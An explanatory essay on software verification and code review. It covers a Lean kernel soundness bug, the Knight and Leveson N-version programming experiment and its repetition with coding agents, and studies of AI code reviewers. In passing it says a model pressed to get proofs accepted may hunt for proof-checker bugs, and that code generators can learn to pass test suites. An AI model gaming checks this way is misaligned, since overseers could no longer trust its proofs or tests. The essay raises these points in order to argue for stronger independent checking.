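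In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel did not check some of the information in certain complicated definitions, so a specially built proof could establish any statement, even a false one. Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short example and reported it, and Lean released a fix the same day.

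A week-old version of nanoda had accepted the false proof too. In a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura explains that nanoda checked what the kernel had missed, but had an unrelated bug that the proof also exploited. The current version of nanoda no longer had that bug. lean4lean shared the kernel's error because its author had copied the design of that part from the official kernel.

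Independent checkers therefore help most when their authors don't reuse one another's work and users keep them up to date. This matters for AI-written proofs because a model under pressure to get proofs accepted may search for errors in proof checkers. The July bug gives little reason to doubt lean-zip, since a proof could exploit it only by bypassing Lean's normal checks on definitions. Even a perfect kernel would have accepted lean-zip's proofs, and the overflow would still have been in the runtime.

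### An older dispute about proving programs

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such proofs decades before anyone could produce them easily. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result, and that a written proof alone isn't enough. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to give them this attention. They also thought that the specifications of real systems would be enormous and incomplete, and that changing a program could mean starting its proof again. In a response to an earlier version of the paper, Dijkstra compared it to a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages.

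The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people have to observe the machine to learn whether it behaves as the proof assumes. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. A group of verification researchers protested that he had misrepresented their goals. A proof can be a good reason to trust a program without guaranteeing how the hardware will behave.

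Machine checking has answered the complaint that nobody would read the proofs, because a kernel checks every step. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described now takes place around the checker, as people such as Kumar and Gopinathan try to break it and others repair it. One well-tested checker can then check thousands of proofs that no person will ever read.

Language models have also weakened the objection about changing programs. The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. By contrast, ImperialViolet reports that several models could prove the facts about Zstandard's tables in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite the table-building code to make it easier to reason about. Larger programs may be harder to maintain this way,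 and de Moura calls the burden of maintaining proofs "real and unavoidable" in his slides for a 2026 talk, *Lean*.

The objection about specifications has held up better. lean-zip's main theorem takes only a few lines, partly because it leaves out the format, the size of the output and files made by other programs, so its shortness does little to refute De Millo and colleagues. De Moura accepts that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses what people meant.

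Fetzer's distinction also holds, though developers can prove more of the system before they have to rely on observation. The overflow in Lean's runtime was a software error, so they could model the runtime formally and prove that it has no such errors. That proof would rely on a model of the processor, and Rinard's tests of Axon found a mistake in such a model by running instructions on real hardware.

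### De Moura's proposal and the library people actually use

De Moura wants developers to rebuild the most important software with proofs, one layer at a time. This includes cryptography, basic libraries, databases such as SQLite, the code that reads web traffic, and compilers. De Moura argues that human review is not enough. For two years, reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed private data, and AI now produces code far faster than people can read it. Test suites don't solve the problem either, because a code generator can learn to pass them. In De Moura's view, proofs used to take too much work for most software, and AI has removed this obstacle.

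The proposal also includes using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification. A person and a model write this program first. The model then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. For a task such as sorting or decompression, writing the slow program is much easier than describing the behaviour in logic, and the program can be run and tested.

De Moura is Lean's chief architect, so the essay is partly an argument for his own platform. It claims that nobody can game a proof. That is true only if the specification is complete, because the functions that leave their data unchanged can satisfy an incomplete one. The essay acknowledges that zlib is an easy case, since the library does one thing at a time and has a clear published standard. A database, by contrast, has to survive power failures and serve many users at once.

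Speed is another obstacle. In 2012 Regehr offered to use a proved version of the compression program gzip on a Linux machine if it was "respectably fast". ImperialViolet's Zstandard decompressor, a learning exercise, was ten times slower than the standard tool. De Moura compares Lean's performance to that of Haskell and OCaml, and the unfinished fourth step of lean-zip was meant to narrow the gap with C.

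The most serious objection is that people still use the C library, and Claude proved nothing about it. Even people who install lean-zip may still be running the C library. As of March 2026, Morrison's README described the package as a way to call the C library from Lean, and its examples used Zlib.compress. The theorem is about a different function, ZlibEncode.compress.

The C library keeps needing repairs. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (Roelofs and Adler, 2026) lists the changes in zlib 1.4, released in November. One repaired function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Claude Opus 5.5 found another memory error. Lean's array checks prevent these kinds of error, which supports de Moura's case for rebuilding. But several of these errors were in specialised functions that some programs depend on, and a replacement would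 have to provide those functions before everybody could switch.

Developers can avoid a full switch by proving properties of the code they already ship. In *Formally verifying zlib*, Cuoq (2012) took up Regehr's offer by starting on the C source. De Moura's slides describe a current example at Microsoft, where engineers write the cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and a tool translates it into Lean for the proofs. The proofs then apply to the code that customers run, though people have to trust the translator.

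Amazon handles the problem differently for Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. Engineers keep a proved model in Lean and a separate production version in Rust, and run about 100 million random tests every night to look for disagreements between them. They release a new version only when the model, the proofs and the tests are all up to date. Random tests could compare lean-zip with the C library in the same way. Each disagreement would produce a specific file to investigate, and the fault might be in either program or in the standard.

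## Independent versions and independent reviewers: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Comparing two programs, as Amazon does for Cedar, misses any error that both programs share. The same limit applies when a second person or AI model reviews a change. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input, and others have now repeated the experiment with coding agents.

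### Voting among programs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from the same description. Every program runs on each input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With three programs, the vote can fail only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails on a share p of inputs, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

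3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

If three versions of a program fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, majority voting cuts the failure rate to about three in a million. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe hopes that developers could test each version less, or check two programs against each other instead of working out the right answers by hand. Someone also suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

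Some real systems already used two programs. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the outputs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students each write the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar data, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and every student got a different set so the tests would not remove the same faults from every program.

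Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs.

Independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails are

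P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, about 126 of the million inputs would have made two or more fail. The experiment found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

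Voting would still have reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one input in a million, roughly 40 times less often than it did.

### Why the programs failed together

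About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians agree to five decimal places, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the angles as equal.

Another fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if, seen from one of the points, the other two are in the same direction (an angle of zero) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and more than one student forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

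Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. The students had not copied from one another, since the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because researchers had already used an earlier version and found its ambiguities.

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 expresses this idea mathematically. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. For a random input, the chance that two versions both fail is

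average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the chance of both failing on the same input would be only the square of the average failure rate. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. The average failure rate is one in 1,000, so under independence both versions would fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on one in 10,000. Keeping the programmers apart doesn't reduce this rate, because it doesn't make the hard inputs any easier.

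### The dispute with UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early proponent of N-version programming, and several former students rejected the experiment. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

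Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published a test of independence. Their specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

The best evidence in the reply came from a larger experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures, so careless development is unlikely to explain the original result. But all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had tested, and wrote that N-version programming might still be useful.

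Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability such software needs. US aviation rules allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, and nobody can test for long enough to observe coincident failures that rare.

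### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Writing extra versions of a program used to multiply the cost of a project. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs, but the others produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

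Most of the faulty programs had the same mistake. The specification requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents wrote code that calculates the circle passing through all three, which can be enormous if the points are almost in a line. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

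Ron and colleagues also simulated voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. In the worst groups, at least two programs failed on each of 419 inputs, so voting could not correct those failures.

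A broader study found smaller gains. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, many of them small or old, on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

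Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, so better models may not be more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

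### What a second reviewer adds

Many teams, including Anthropic, now have an AI model review AI-written code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection altogether, and that several agents should have to agree before a change is merged. It also concedes that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write.

Suppose a program contains 100 bugs, and reviewers A and B each miss 30. If their misses are independent, B misses 30% of the 30 bugs that A missed, so both reviewers miss 9. If B instead misses 70% of the bugs that A missed, both miss 21, even though B still misses only 30 in total. The table adds two other kinds of check.

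| Check after reviewer A | Share it misses of A's 30 missed bugs | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| A again, with the same result | 100% | 30 |
| B, with similar blind spots | 70% | 21 |
| A weaker check that independently misses half of all bugs | 50% | 15 |
| B, if independent of A | 30% | 9 |

A weaker check can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that misses the same bugs as A. An overseer needs to know how many of the bugs missed by the other checks each check catches, and a reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't show this.

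One study provides the data to calculate this figure for people and an AI reviewer. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the project accepted the change and missed the other half, which people discovered later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original changes without telling them that there was a bug. The top five comments from the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, included 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed.

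Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 missed 17.9% of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 14%, so their misses overlap somewhat more than chance, but they still complement each other well. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for both. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two large private code repositories, where reviewers more often needed to know about the rest of the project.

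*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), whose systems included some built on the older GPT-5.2, gives a lower estimate, with the best systems catching about a third of known defects. It also shows that useful comments can be a misleading sign of how many defects a tool catches. Under the benchmark's grading, people would have found 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

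### Asking the same reviewer to try harder

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 Django patches written by coding agents. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests.

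| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

More effort helped, but every model still accepted nearly half or more of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, 83.3% of patches are correct before review. Of the patches Opus accepts at high effort, 91.2% would be correct.

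These figures may be too harsh. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked, so some of the apparent mistakes could have been reasonable decisions. The lead researcher also develops an AI review tool, though the results don't make such tools look good.

Running the same review again would probably have achieved little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that Opus's reviews were close to the case in the first row of the table above, where a repeated review catches none of the 30 bugs.

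### Changing the model

Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer. A lightweight model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

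Having a stronger reviewer also mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One model wrote a program for each of 116 contest problems, and a reviewer could return the program unchanged or rewrite it, but could not run it.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
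| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's work worse, fixing 3 programs and breaking 13 compared with Claude alone. If a reviewer can change code, its changes also need checking, for example by running the old tests on the new version. GPT-5.5 considerably improved its own programs by reviewing them, so self-review can help.

Researchers have also asked whether models favour their own code. Comparing scores can mislead, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, because a good model's answers may deserve the higher marks it gives them. For code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the model's verdicts with test results. If a model approves 90 of its programs and only 80 pass the tests, it has overrated them. But a model that approved ten bad programs and rejected ten good ones would show no bias by this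 measure. Removing favouritism would not remove the blind spots a model has as both author and reviewer.

Song's results suggest that starting a new conversation does little to improve Claude's review of its own work. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had done the writing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

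### Changing the specification or the method

Two different models can still misread a request in the same way, particularly if one relies on a description the other wrote. Yang and colleagues observed AI reviewers trusting misleading descriptions and code comments. A reviewer should therefore have the user's original request as well as the author's account of the change.

A team can go further by having two people write separate specifications. Knight and Leveson mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that compared two independent formal specifications before anybody wrote the programs. In another experiment, Kelly and Avizienis used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, so any misunderstanding that person had could appear in all of them. The same can happen when a model restates its own plan in a different form or writes the tests for its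 own code.

Changing the method can also help, since reading, testing and proof tend to miss different bugs. AI reviewers mostly read. In Yang and colleagues' study, even Opus 5 spent only 9.7% of its turns running code and most of the rest reading and searching.

### What people catch

Human review was once much more formal. Michael Fagan developed code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. A small team studied the code in advance, then met to go through it, and each member had a set role. In 1976 Fagan reported that inspections had found 82% of the errors in one business program. The 82% is a share of the errors that were eventually found, so the true rate may have been lower.

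Most teams now use a lighter process in which one or a few colleagues read each change when they have time. In the projects that Yang and colleagues studied, reviewers caught about half of the sampled bugs. People were better than the AI reviewers at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

AI-written code may also be harder to review. Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that programmers have to understand the code before they can write a change themselves. Somebody who approves an agent's change can skip this step without realising it, because people often overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. A reviewer can often catch people's mistakes by thinking about the problem differently, but a language model writes code that looks right even when it is wrong, and people tend to trust automated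 systems too much.

Spinellis relies mainly on general psychology, and there is less direct evidence. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents' changes contained more redundant code than people's, yet reviewers responded to them more neutrally or positively. This fits Spinellis's account, but polite comments don't prove that the reviewers missed anything. The eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) labelled some code as AI-written and found that participants scrutinised it as closely as the other code but spent more time on it. People had written all the code, so the experiment measured the effect of the label, not of AI-written mistakes.

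Giving a human reviewer an AI's comments doesn't necessarily help either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

### Who reviews the code now

The *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026* surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Review capacity was the main bottleneck in delivering software for 45%. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

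In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before accepting it, but 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail. The survey also found that 74% said a person usually or always verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check removes false alarms but can't catch a bug that the AI didn't flag.

JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that line-by-line reading can't keep up, and that review tools should show people which parts of a change are risky or uncertain. The company, which makes programming tools, developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed another 43 professionals. This work shows what developers want, but not whether such tools would help them catch more bugs. If the risk estimates came from the model that wrote the code, they could also steer reviewers away from mistakes the model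 had failed to detect.

Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, would decide which changes need human review by how much damage a mistake could do. He would send changes to payments, access rights or databases, whoever wrote them, to an engineer responsible for that area. Most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes already go out without human review. To check such a policy, a team could have people closely review a random sample of the changes that only an AI had approved, and record the bugs that reach users. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track those bugs.
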